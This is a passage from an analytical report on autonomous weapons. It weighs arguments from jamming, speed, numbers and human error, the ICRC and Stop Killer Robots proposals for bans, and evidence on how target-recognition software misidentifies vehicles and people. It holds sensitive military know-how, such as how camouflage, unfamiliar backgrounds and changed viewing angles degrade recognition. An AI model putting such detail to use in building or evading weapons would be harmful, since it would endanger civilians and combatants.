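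Links that resist jamming weaken the argument further. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Over longer distances, crews can use satellite internet. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways*, describes a heavy attack drone that operators can control from a room anywhere in Ukraine.

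Supporters can reply that a cable limits how far a drone can fly, and that an enemy will look for ways to disrupt satellite links too. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk. That also applies to autonomous weapons, since an enemy who cannot jam a drone can try to deceive its camera. The case for autonomy is strongest when nobody has located the target and no link works in the area. Armies face that problem, but most of the jamming in Ukraine is a reason for better navigation and terminal guidance, which leave the choice of target to a person.

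### Speed

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, bases his case for autonomous weapons on situations in which a person would be too slow. On a podcast in March 2026, he imagined the United States having 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. An operator might not be able to tell what to shoot at, and Michael thought an autonomous response in space would carry little risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". His other example was a laser that shoots down drones attacking a base where soldiers are asleep.

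Hardly anyone objects to either example, and Phalanx has worked on the same principle since 1980. Michael raised them in a dispute with Anthropic, which did not want the military to use its AI in fully autonomous weapons. He says the company offered exceptions for both, but he turned them down because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years, and the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". Anthropic disputes parts of this account and argued at the time that leading AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

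Missile defence is a poor precedent for a weapon that searches for people. The attacker decides when a missile arrives, and the missile's course towards a ship or base shows that it is a threat. When a drone searches a village for soldiers, the side that launched it has chosen when to attack, and nothing about a man walking down a road shows as clearly that he is a soldier.

Supporters answer that some ground targets are also exposed only briefly, such as missile launchers whose crews fire and then drive off to hide. But if a launcher stays in place for several minutes, a person still has time to look at a picture and approve the attack as long as the link works, so the argument from speed depends here on the argument from jamming.

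BAE Systems also argues that people cannot decide within the few seconds that terminal homing takes. That is true, but homing starts after someone has chosen the target. BAE's definition of "autonomous engagement" refers to targets or aim points "chosen by human operators", so its argument supports weapons that the Pentagon already calls semi-autonomous.

Opponents also worry about speed. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting might outpace people's ability to check it. If armies automate because their enemies have done so, they create some of the time pressure they then cite as a reason for automating.

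### Numbers

Ukraine ordered 200,000 drones for delivery in 2023 and had trained 10,000 pilots by that summer, according to Hammes. He expects armies to have thousands of drones in the air at once and thinks autonomy is the only practical way to use them. The Pentagon also plans to spend far more on autonomy. It asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

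Work gives the example of the CBU-105, whose 40 submunitions strike within seconds of release. If a person had to approve each strike, it would take 40 operators, each watching one submunition and approving or aborting its attack. This is a good argument against requiring approval for every explosion. It applies less to weapons that search for targets, because a person has already chosen the group of vehicles that the CBU-105 attacks.

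An operator also doesn't have to watch a drone for its whole flight. If drones need approval only when they find a possible target, one person can handle many of them. Supporters of autonomous attack can fairly reply that a massed attack would produce many requests at once, and that an operator who approves a target every few seconds exercises little judgment. How well people check machines under such pressure is an empirical question. A commander could also reduce that pressure by launching fewer drones at a time.

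Using large numbers of identical weapons creates a risk that they will all make the same mistake, whereas frightened soldiers tend to make different ones. Zachary Kallenborn, a CSIS researcher, points out in Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* that if one drone in a swarm of 1,000 is prone to a particular mistake, the other 999 could be too.

At least one manufacturer says its buyers want to keep the operator. Fortem, an American company, makes a drone that chases other drones and catches them in a net. Its co-founder Adam Robertson told Undark that "without exception, our customers want a human in that loop". Robertson has a reason to sound reassuring, but if he is right, buyers want a human involved even in a defensive machine that does not target people, for which the case for autonomy is easiest to make.

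### Human error

People with full control of their weapons often kill the wrong people. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces to misidentified targets. Human operators made most of those misidentifications. He also cites the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Work blames overload, since the ship's commanders were trying to deal with aircraft and gunboats at the same time.

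Hammes adds that fatigue, anger and prejudice have led soldiers to kill. Riesen stresses fear, telling Undark that a soldier who expects to die will shoot first, whereas an army can program a machine to hold its fire as long as there is doubt, because losing the machine costs only money. NSCAI, a national commission that advised the US government on AI, concluded that well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons could reduce accidental attacks and civilian casualties, and leave better records for auditors.

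The figures from Afghanistan can't show that machines would do better. People made nearly all the identifications in that war, so they were bound to make most of the mistakes. Work does not give error rates for people and machines on the same targets in the same conditions, which a useful comparison would need. He expects improvement in "certain domains, such as air defense and air combat", which leaves out the places where most civilians are.

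The Vincennes shootdown is also an awkward example for supporters of autonomous weapons. According to Work, software to combine and process the ship's data might have prevented the disaster. That supports giving the crew better information, which would not have required taking the decision to fire away from them. Supporters disagree about what kind of failure it was. Brennan Deveraux, a US Army major who favours autonomous weapons, lists it among the accidents that people have tolerated in defensive systems with autonomous features.

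Riesen's argument about fear works against sending a frightened soldier but not against using a remote pilot, who is also not aboard the aircraft if it is lost. He also replies that drone pilots can develop post-traumatic stress at a terminal in Nevada, and that a state should not expose its soldiers to needless harm. This is a serious reason to relieve the pilot, but it does not show that the machine would choose better.

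*Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, challenges the assumption that killing becomes more moral as it becomes less emotional. The paper is about systematic killing and begins with letters between the philosopher Günther Anders and Claude Eatherly, an American pilot tormented by guilt over his minor part in bombing Hiroshima. Anders feared that technology let people do terrible things "unknowingly and indirectly". Anger has caused many massacres, but its absence doesn't protect anyone if the orders are bad or the description of the enemy is too broad.

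### Control before launch

All four arguments claim that people can stay in control of a weapon that needs no human input after launch. They call for upstream control, the judgment people exercise beforehand when they design and test the weapon and choose the type of target, the area and the time. Hammes says that a human "starts the loop" even with a landmine, because somebody set the weight that triggers it and decided where to put it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published Work's seven principles in 2021. They require a responsible human chain of command to start every attack with enough information to judge whether it is lawful, after which the weapon may finish alone.

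Deveraux (2026) has developed this position furthest, in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College. His first premise is that autonomous weapons exist and will probably spread within a few years, while binding international limits are unlikely. His second is that the debate focuses too much on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. By then, people have designed the weapon, given it a mission and decided when and where to use it. The weapon can act independently only as far as they allowed, so in his view a human is always in the loop if the loop includes those earlier decisions.

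He infers from this that people remain responsible for whatever the weapon does, and that policy should specify what they must do before launch. He finds that American policy covers development in detail but is vague about use, and notes that the Pentagon's short directive uses "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. He wants the Pentagon to replace "appropriate levels of human judgment" with definite requirements. In his view, if a trained staff has planned a lawful attack and met those requirements, the commander has exercised enough judgment to launch.

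Deveraux would redefine the loop to include every decision about a weapon's design and use, "precluding the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". By that definition, even a drone that somebody launched carelessly over a city is under human control. The definition is useful for assigning blame, but it can't distinguish a careful attack from a reckless one. His four employment principles are needed to make that distinction, and the table applies them to the invented case of the rocket launcher in the woodland.

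| Principle | What Deveraux proposes | The launcher in the woodland |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Certified operators, and one organisation in charge of doctrine and training | The brigade's planners include an operator trained on this weapon |
| Authority | Written rules on which commander may release which weapon, with higher approval for more controversial ones | The brigade commander may launch without asking the Pentagon |
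| Restrictions | Limits on targets, area, flight path and time without human contact, mostly set for each mission | Rocket launchers only, in this woodland, for thirty minutes |
| Accountability | Compulsory reports and investigations, and possibly a database of accidents like the one for aviation | Investigators examine the whole mission if the drone hits the tractor |

The first two principles resemble existing practice for artillery and scatterable mines. Deveraux warns against reserving approval for the most senior leaders, because that would turn an everyday weapon into a strategic one. He does not think a commander must lose the job over an accident. Among supporters, Hammes holds the commander and operator responsible, as with any weapon, while Riesen thinks developers, testers and decision-makers share responsibility.

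The restrictions matter most for civilians, but Deveraux is reluctant to make them strict. He writes that the Pentagon could meet the most pressing international concerns by allowing attacks only on easily distinguished targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles. He advises against this because it would make the weapons less useful. He would rather forbid certain actions and let commanders judge the rest. He considers prohibiting attacks on people and on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, though this might well protect truck-mounted launchers too.

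In one of Deveraux's scenarios, drones watch a road that the enemy needs for fuel and ammunition, and commanders may allow them to attack whenever three or more vehicles appear together. An aid convoy would fit that description. Deveraux also suggests time limits, but these wouldn't help the drones distinguish aid lorries from enemy ones. He assumes that the first such weapons would operate far from civilians and friendly troops, and that targeting technology will improve considerably. The War College's summary of *A Human-Centric Framework* lists "creative speculation" among the paper's methods.

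The historical precedents are also weaker than Deveraux implies. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for a ship beyond the horizon, but never fired it at an enemy. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System never entered service. Both show that American forces were willing to develop weapons that search for targets, but not how such weapons behave in war.

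Mines have a much longer record, which is at least as much evidence against upstream control as for it. The soldier who buried a mine chose the place and the trigger, but the mine could still kill a farmer after the war. Deveraux answers that commanders could switch off an "aerial minefield" of drones or send it elsewhere, and that it would leave no unexploded ordnance. But switching it off requires a working link, and part of the case for autonomy is that jamming may cut that link. A built-in time limit, which he includes among his possible restrictions, would be more dependable.

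### What changes after launch

Upstream control depends on a forecast. The officer in the woodland example may have checked that no civilians were there, but the tractor arrives after that check.

Work replies that all weapons have this gap. No one can recall an artillery shell, and no one has ever required real-time supervision of unguided weapons. He warns that if governments required it for precise weapons, commanders might turn to cruder ones that kill more civilians. Deveraux quotes the US delegation to the UN talks, which made a similar comparison in 2018. The delegation argued that an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex would be analogous to artillery fire on the same area.

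The comparison works for the headquarters because a person has judged the entire complex to be a military objective. It fails for a weapon with a search area as large as the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System's, because no commander could lawfully shell all that countryside on the chance of hitting a launcher. Gunners know where their shell should hit, whereas whoever launches a searching weapon leaves the exact place, time and object open, so more can turn out differently from the forecast.

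Supporters can propose limiting the search to a smaller area and a shorter time. This makes predictions of what the weapon will hit much more reliable, but it also removes much of the reason for searching. A commander who knows that a launcher will be in one small wood for the next ten minutes can often send a piloted drone with terminal guidance instead. Searching weapons are most valuable when people know least about where the target is, which is also when they are least able to judge before launch what the weapon will hit. The case for them is good where little besides the target could match the description the weapon searches for, and poor on a road that civilians also use.

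Deveraux expects many strikes in a coordinated attack deep in enemy territory to go unobserved, and he accepts that people might not even know when an aerial minefield had struck something. This weakens his fourth principle, because people cannot investigate an accident they have not noticed. He proposes surveillance afterwards to confirm the strikes and check that the weapons worked as intended. The pilots who reportedly carried out such surveillance near Chasiv Yar could not tell what the drones had detected before attacking.

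## The case for prohibiting some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross agrees with Hammes and Deveraux that a person always decides to attack, even when the weapon picks the target, but it draws a very different conclusion. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that whoever switches on the weapon must judge beforehand whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, anywhere in the search area and at any moment until the weapon stops. This is possible only if the range of possible outcomes is small. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon and restricts all the others.

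Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a similar treaty, but its argument starts from the moral claim that a machine should not decide to kill a person. People often treat its position and the Red Cross's as the same, though better technology could weaken much of the Red Cross's argument without weakening the campaign's.

### What the Red Cross would ban and limit

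The ICRC's first ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Using one would be "tantamount to blind firing". The ban is meant to cover weapons whose software keeps learning after launch, and swarms whose members interact in ways nobody planned.

The second ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's reasons mostly concern how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who is shooting is a lawful target, but the law protects the same soldier seconds later if he is unconscious or trying to surrender. Signs of surrender are also ambiguous. Some states, including the United States, treat a white flag as an offer to talk, while others, including France, treat it as surrender. A man laying down his rifle and a man about to shoulder one may look alike to a sensor. Large numbers of these weapons sent against enemy troops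 might kill everyone, including those who had given up, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

All other autonomous weapons would stay legal within limits. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian lorry is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers to the front, which a general target profile can't account for. The treaty would limit the search area, the duration and the number of attacks, and would allow these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Where feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Otherwise, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

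The ICRC says armed forces already use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way, so the treaty would mainly stop them from relaxing the limits they now follow. Governments are not close to agreeing on it. The draft that experts discussed in Geneva in August 2026 lacked both the ban on weapons that target people and the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed adding both. In November, a UN conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

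### What Stop Killer Robots would ban

Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* applies to every weapon that detects and attacks a target based on sensor data, without an immediate human command. The campaign would ban those that do not allow "meaningful human control", such as weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, or whose type of target could change during a mission without a person's approval. It would also ban all autonomous weapons that target people, "even when used with human control". For the rest, it wants rules to ensure that users understand the weapon and the place where they use it.

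The phrase about human control refers to control through supervision or through limits on time and place. If a person must approve each shot, the weapon falls outside the campaign's definition. The campaign would therefore ban a sentry gun that fires at intruders by itself while a guard watches, but not a remotely piloted drone used to kill them.

The campaign's policy on weapons that attack objects is looser than the ICRC's. It requires control, but does not confine the weapons to targets that are military by nature or to places without civilians. A drone that seeks out and attacks lorries would automatically break the ICRC's rules, but its legality under the campaign's rules would depend on how well its users understood and limited it.

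The campaign says 130 countries support some kind of binding treaty (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

### Death decided by sensor data

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that these weapons would "reduce people to data points". The campaign considers it an affront to human dignity to let a machine choose whom to kill, because no machine can recognise a person as a person or understand what it means to end a life.

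Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, added that the victim would have no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity. He also thought the people on whose behalf the machine kills would lose some of their own dignity by giving up the chance to make a moral decision. Sharkey (2019) describes Heyns's argument in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, a survey of the debate.

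In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the German political scientists Rosert and Sauer urge campaigners to put the dignity argument first. They accept that machines might one day learn to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which would undermine a ban based on the danger to civilians. They also object that such a ban would imply that machines may kill soldiers. The dignity argument has neither weakness. More accurate sensors can't answer it, because the objection is that no person made the decision to kill. Perhaps a machine with real moral understanding could, but Sharkey doubts that anyone will ever build one.

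The usual reply is that the dignity argument would also condemn weapons that are not autonomous. Saxton (2016), in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*, asks whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with more dignity than soldiers killed by an autonomous gun would. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) points out that artillery and bombers put distance between killer and victim long before AI did. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that always offends against dignity and is shared by all autonomous weapons but no others. Sharkey, who wants a ban, concludes that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity but are not unique in this, and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

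Campaigners can reasonably argue that artillery is different because somebody decided where and when the shell should land, whereas nobody makes that decision about a person whom a searching drone happens to find. The same objection applies to mines, but campaigners can accept that. The ICRC describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and most states banned the anti-personnel kind in 1997. However, Rosert and Sauer recall that the campaign against mines succeeded by portraying them as unable to tell a soldier from a civilian. The precedent therefore shows that governments will ban a weapon that people set off by their presence, but not that they will do so for the sake of dignity.

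It is also hard to say what the gunner's decision does for the soldier being shelled, who is as anonymous to the gunner as to a drone. Heyns's point about mercy doesn't help much here, because a gunner miles away can't hear an appeal either. Saxton adds that even when soldiers can show mercy, doing so usually goes beyond their duty in war. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, therefore treats dignity arguments as claims that soldiers have moral rights beyond those in the law of war.

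Rosert and Sauer argue that the difference matters to the person who dies, but even more to the society that does the killing. They say that if no soldier carries the burden of having killed, that society may lose touch with humanitarian norms. This version of the argument is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what the victim knows or feels. It is also partly a prediction about how societies behave, so evidence could count against it but not against the purely moral claim.

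### Unpredictability

Better engineering can address part of the ICRC's argument about unpredictable weapons. Designers can stop the software from changing after launch, narrow the target profile and test the weapon in realistic conditions. A weapon that became predictable enough would then fall outside the proposed ban.

It is less clear how well users must understand a weapon. The ICRC wants them to be able to predict its effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and also to explain them. Suppose a weapon that uses image recognition hits the right vehicles in thousands of trials, but its developers can't explain what it responds to. Users could predict its effects fairly well in similar conditions, but the ICRC's wording, read strictly, would still ban it. One argument for the strict reading is that without an explanation, nobody knows which change in conditions will make the weapon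 fail.

Technology can do much less about changes in the surroundings, such as the tractor arriving after the drone has left. An enemy will also try to deceive or hack the drone, so the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Supporters can fairly reply that soldiers are unpredictable too, and that an officer can't fully explain why a frightened private opened fire. But the officer can ask the private why, and the private may also notice that the situation has changed.

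### The political cost of war

Sharkey reports another common argument, that governments will start wars more readily if they don't have to risk their own soldiers. Rosert and Sauer think that modern warfare, especially in democracies, already places little burden on most voters, and that autonomous weapons would remove part of the moral burden as well. Better technology makes this problem worse, because more effective weapons spare more of the attacker's soldiers.

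The argument applies to every weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger, including cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Few people would want soldiers to die so that their government is more careful. Autonomy could also let a country fight a larger campaign with fewer people, but neither Sharkey nor Rosert and Sauer give an example of a war that began for this reason. The argument also fits badly with a partial ban. Autonomous weapons that destroy radars and tanks also make it easier to attack, perhaps more so than weapons that target individual soldiers, and both the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would allow them.

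### Spread to armed groups

In its August working paper, the ICRC warns that, based on experience with other weapons, armed groups, criminals and terrorists may acquire or modify weapons that target people. It also says police might use them, although human rights law lets police use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

The ICRC blog essay *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite danger. It argues that the capacity to build autonomous weapons is concentrated in a few countries and companies, and notes that the United States, China and Russia accounted for just over half of the world's military spending in 2025. This is probably right about the most advanced systems, but it applies less to simple drones. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia ran on a cheap commercial computer, and the developers who used Claude for their swarm project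 appear to have been freelancers. States can also spread such drones, as Turkey did with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

Technical progress won't solve this problem, because it makes the weapons cheaper and easier to copy. If a drone had a lock that let only its owner launch it, the lock would help if somebody stole the drone, but not if somebody copied its software.

A treaty could reduce what terrorist groups are able to buy, steal or receive from friendly governments, even though opponents of a ban are right that a group willing to bomb a market will ignore the treaty. Most of this effect would come from the ban on weapons that target people, since a munition that recognises only tanks is of little use to a terrorist. The ban would do much less against a group that can assemble its own drones from commercial parts, so a treaty would probably slow the spread of these weapons without stopping it.

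### States that ignore a ban

A ban could also put the countries that obey it at a disadvantage. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* answers that diplomacy has worked before, against landmines. According to the ICRC, the number of mine victims has fallen greatly since the 1997 treaty, but military powers are reluctant to give up mines before their potential adversaries do.

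The ICRC finds that bans have worked best against weapons that nobody had yet used in battle, such as certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in 1995. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people before anyone uses them in battle. But if Kokhanovskyy's account of Chasiv Yar is accurate, Ukraine already used such a weapon in 2024. The laser ban is also a weaker precedent because armies could do without blinding lasers, while a drone that can kill soldiers despite jamming is worth far more to an army under attack.

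Cheating would be hard to detect, too, because a software update could turn a drone that attacks vehicles into one that attacks people.

Supporters of a ban make a stronger case when they point out how much a country that obeyed would keep. It would still have automatic missile defences, weapons that search for tanks and radars, and drones that steer themselves to a person a pilot has chosen. It could even use autonomous weapons against an enemy's illegal drones, since a drone is an object. It would lose the ability to hunt foot soldiers where no radio link works. The United States has many other ways to attack them, but the loss could be much more serious for Ukraine, which faces a larger army and heavy jamming.

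### Machines that might spare civilians

A ban could lead to more deaths if machines made fewer mistakes than frightened or angry soldiers. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* asks whether the dignity argument might instead favor a precise weapon that kills at once over a crude one that leaves people to die slowly.

*The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) makes the most careful version of this objection. It would allow an autonomous weapon only where the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. By this test, autonomous weapons might be acceptable fairly soon in the air and at sea, but might not be acceptable for decades, if ever, in close fighting in dense cities.

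The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. The ICRC would also allow autonomous weapons against aircraft and warships where there are no civilians, and neither side wants them used in city fighting now. They disagree about using them against soldiers in open country. Precision would spare few civilians there, because few are present. It could mainly spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, but only if the weapon could recognise that they are, as well as hit accurately.

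A machine might still learn to recognise surrender better than tired soldiers do. The ICRC would then lose its main legal reason for banning weapons that target people, though it also calls them ethically unacceptable. Stop Killer Robots would still call for a ban, and would have to accept that some people might die as a result. States already accept this risk with chemical weapons, which they have banned even where gas might kill fewer people than shells.

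### Three weapons under the two policies

The table shows how each policy would probably treat three weapons, assuming that the first two are predictable and well tested.

| Weapon | ICRC | Stop Killer Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a warship in the open sea | Would permit it, because it targets missiles and sailors can stop it | Would permit it under meaningful human control |
| Anti-tank munition over open desert | Would permit it with limits on area, time and number of attacks | Would permit it if users understand the weapon and the area, and can limit where and how long it operates |
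| Drone that hunts people in a town | Would ban it for targeting people; the presence of civilians would also rule it out | Would ban it for targeting people, even with a supervisor |

The ICRC cites guns like Phalanx as weapons that armed forces already use under supervision. But it would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians or civilian buildings, and its paper makes no exception for missile defence. Read literally, this rule would forbid a ship's crew to use the gun's automatic mode against a missile attack in port, where civilians and civilian buildings are nearby. It would also forbid a city to defend itself with a similar gun. Few governments would accept that. A treaty would need an exception for such defences, with strict supervision.

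The anti-tank munition is a harder case for the dignity argument than for the legal one. A tank has a distinctive shape and remains a military object whatever its crew intend, so the officer who launches the munition can judge the target type in advance with some confidence. The officer would still have to make sure that no herders or aid convoys are in the area. But the tank's crew will die because of sensor data, just like a soldier on foot whom a drone has detected. Both policies draw the line at what the sensor is designed to detect, which makes little difference to the people inside the tank. The ICRC discusses surrender in relation to weapons that target people, but a tank crew may want to surrender too.

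Rosert and Sauer argue that people should always make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, a principle that appears to rule out this munition as well. They warn that stressing the danger to civilians could lead only to restrictions, such as confining the weapons to the high seas. Stop Killer Robots avoids this problem by asking for a narrower ban than its moral claim would support.

Both policies clearly forbid the drone that hunts people in a town. But neither ban would apply if a pilot had to approve each attack, because the drone would no longer be autonomous under either definition. It could still kill the same person, and the bans would protect that person only if the pilot looked closely enough to refuse the attack.

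## Whether a weapon can tell what it is attacking

A weapon that searches for targets on its own compares what its sensors detect with its target profile as the last check before it attacks. Harpy only has to recognise a radio signal, but a weapon that searches with a camera usually relies on software trained on example pictures.

### How the match works

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of recognition by imaging radar, divides the task into two stages. In detection, the software picks out the parts of a large image that might contain a target. In classification, it works out what each part contains.

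Developers train the software on labelled pictures, adjusting it until its answers mostly agree with the labels. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, explains that the trained software then gives each known type of target a score between 0 and 1. People read the score as the probability that this type is in the picture. Somebody has to choose the lowest score that counts as a match. Raising this threshold makes the weapon attack fewer tractors by mistake but miss more tanks. The choice isn't purely technical, because it depends on which mistake the commander would rather risk.

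The software scores an object only against the types it has been trained to recognize. It can give an unfamiliar farm machine a high score as a tank if a tank is the closest match among those types.

### Tanks and people

A tank is fairly easy for software to classify because its shape is distinctive and its legal status is stable. Correctly recognising one settles most of the legal question of whether the object itself may be attacked.

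Confusing one type of tank with another is more common. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes software trained on simulated radar images that mistook 20.4% of the T-72 tanks in the test for T-62s, a similar Soviet design. Overall accuracy was 92% if either answer counted as "main battle tank". This confusion hardly matters if every tank in the area is hostile, but a great deal if an ally drives one of the two types. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72s, so even identifying the type perfectly would not show whose tank it is.

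Software can also detect people, at least close up, but whether someone is a fighter is not visible. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to take to the enemy is a lawful target during the theft. The two would look the same on camera. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain, or move towards enemy lines to get medical care, which could look like an advance.

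Software can only use indirect signs to judge whether someone is a combatant. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer by the monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional attack using technology that it says advanced militaries already have. The software labels four people loading lorries as "military-aged males" because of their size and gait. Another program rates how likely a man is to belong to the enemy army, giving him seven out of ten based partly on his phone calls and social media contacts. Even perfect measurements of gait would not distinguish fighters from civilians of the same age, who walk in much the same way.

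Soldiers rely on indirect signs too, and make terrible mistakes. But a soldier can sometimes shout a warning or wait to see what the person does. Designers could make a machine wait too, but teaching it what to look for would be much harder, because training requires correctly labeled examples, and whoever labels a picture of a man lowering his rifle often has to guess what he intended.

### A worked example

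A recognition system with low error rates can still flag more wrong targets than right ones if real targets are rare. In an invented example, a system correctly flags 95% of tanks and mistakes 2% of other vehicles for tanks. If an army sends it over a district with 20 tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, it will flag 19 tanks and 20 other vehicles, so more than half of the vehicles it would attack are not tanks.

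The same system then searches a smaller area that contains the same 20 tanks but only 20 other vehicles. The expected number of false alarms falls to 0.4, so most searches would produce none.

| | 20 tanks, 1,000 other vehicles | 20 tanks, 20 other vehicles | No tanks, 1,000 other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks flagged | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 20 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 98% | 0% |

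The software is identical in all three columns. Engineers would have to cut its error rate fiftyfold, from 2% to 0.04%, to get the second column's 0.4 false alarms in the first district, but the commander can get the same result by choosing a quieter place. A shorter search also helps, because fewer vehicles drive through the area before it ends.

This is why safety depends so much on limits on where and when a weapon can attack. These limits can be simple. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) describes a test in which a Swedish drone chose and hit a target but relied on a map that a person had drawn. A limit on the number of strikes caps the total damage, but it is less useful because a drone with a single warhead would still have only about an even chance of hitting a tank in the first district.

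The limits also depend on the commander knowing what is in the area. If a convoy of refugees drives into the quiet area, false alarms rise towards those in the first column. The third column shows what happens if the intelligence is wrong and the tanks have left overnight.

### When the battlefield looks different

The example assumes a 2% error rate everywhere, but real error rates change with the surroundings. Lowrance and colleagues describe software that was trained on summer pictures of tanks in the open and then has to find partly hidden tanks in winter. It is likely to make mistakes, because its accuracy depends on how closely the new pictures resemble the training pictures.

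Recognition software can become much less accurate in places where it hasn't trained. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained software to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. It was right 96.8% of the time in the places where it had trained and 22.8% of the time in new ones. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and left only the background, the software still named the right vehicle 75.6% of the time in the familiar places, so it had partly learned where each vehicle was parked. In new places the background misled it, and removing the background improved accuracy by eight percentage points.

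Accuracy also depended on the radar's downward viewing angle. It averaged 57% when that angle was 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. When some vehicle types had no training pictures from an angle but most others did, the software usually mistook the types without pictures for one of the others. Distinguishing 40 civilian models is much harder than telling a tank from a lorry, so a weapon may do better. But the experiment shows that a high score in familiar places is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

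Camouflage causes similar trouble. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They scored it by average precision, a measure out of 100 that rewards finding and naming objects correctly and penalises false alarms. The score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 on 303 pictures of camouflaged vehicles. Most of these were close-ups in which a person could easily see the vehicle, so the main problem was identifying its type. Retraining recovered less than half the loss.

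Extra training can also help less than a buyer would expect from tests on clear pictures. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested software on 18 types of military vehicle. One kind of extra training raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. The researchers then covered the pictures with increasing amounts of simulated snow. Averaged over all amounts, accuracy works out at about 32% with the extra training and 30% without it.

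*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested an off-the-shelf classifier on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos of the fighting in Ukraine. The classifier was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, so an average across all three would have hidden how poorly it did on the third. The paper attributes the difference to video quality.

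*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test, covering eight families of detector and 3,316 video frames recorded at military sites in France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, and tanks and family cars both counted as "vehicles". The best average precision was 29.3%. On a stricter measure, no detector reached 10% for small objects seen from the air, which is how a drone first sees most targets. Some of the errors were harmless, such as drawing a box around a tank that left out the gun barrel. The study deliberately used models without military training, and concluded that such training is still crucial.

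All these results come from research software, and armed forces may well have better software. The public can't check, because the United States, Russia and Ukraine have published no error rates for the recognition software in their weapons. These studies also don't show whether soldiers would do better on the same pictures.

The closest thing to field evidence concerns software that advises people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation into the early use of military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the United States introduced it. The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), adds that there is no evidence that AI from Project Maven, the Pentagon's targeting programme, made targeting more accurate. The software may not have caused the rise, since the number and type of strikes can change for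 other reasons. But the Somalia record does not support the claim that AI has already made strikes safer.

### Stripes and inflatable tanks

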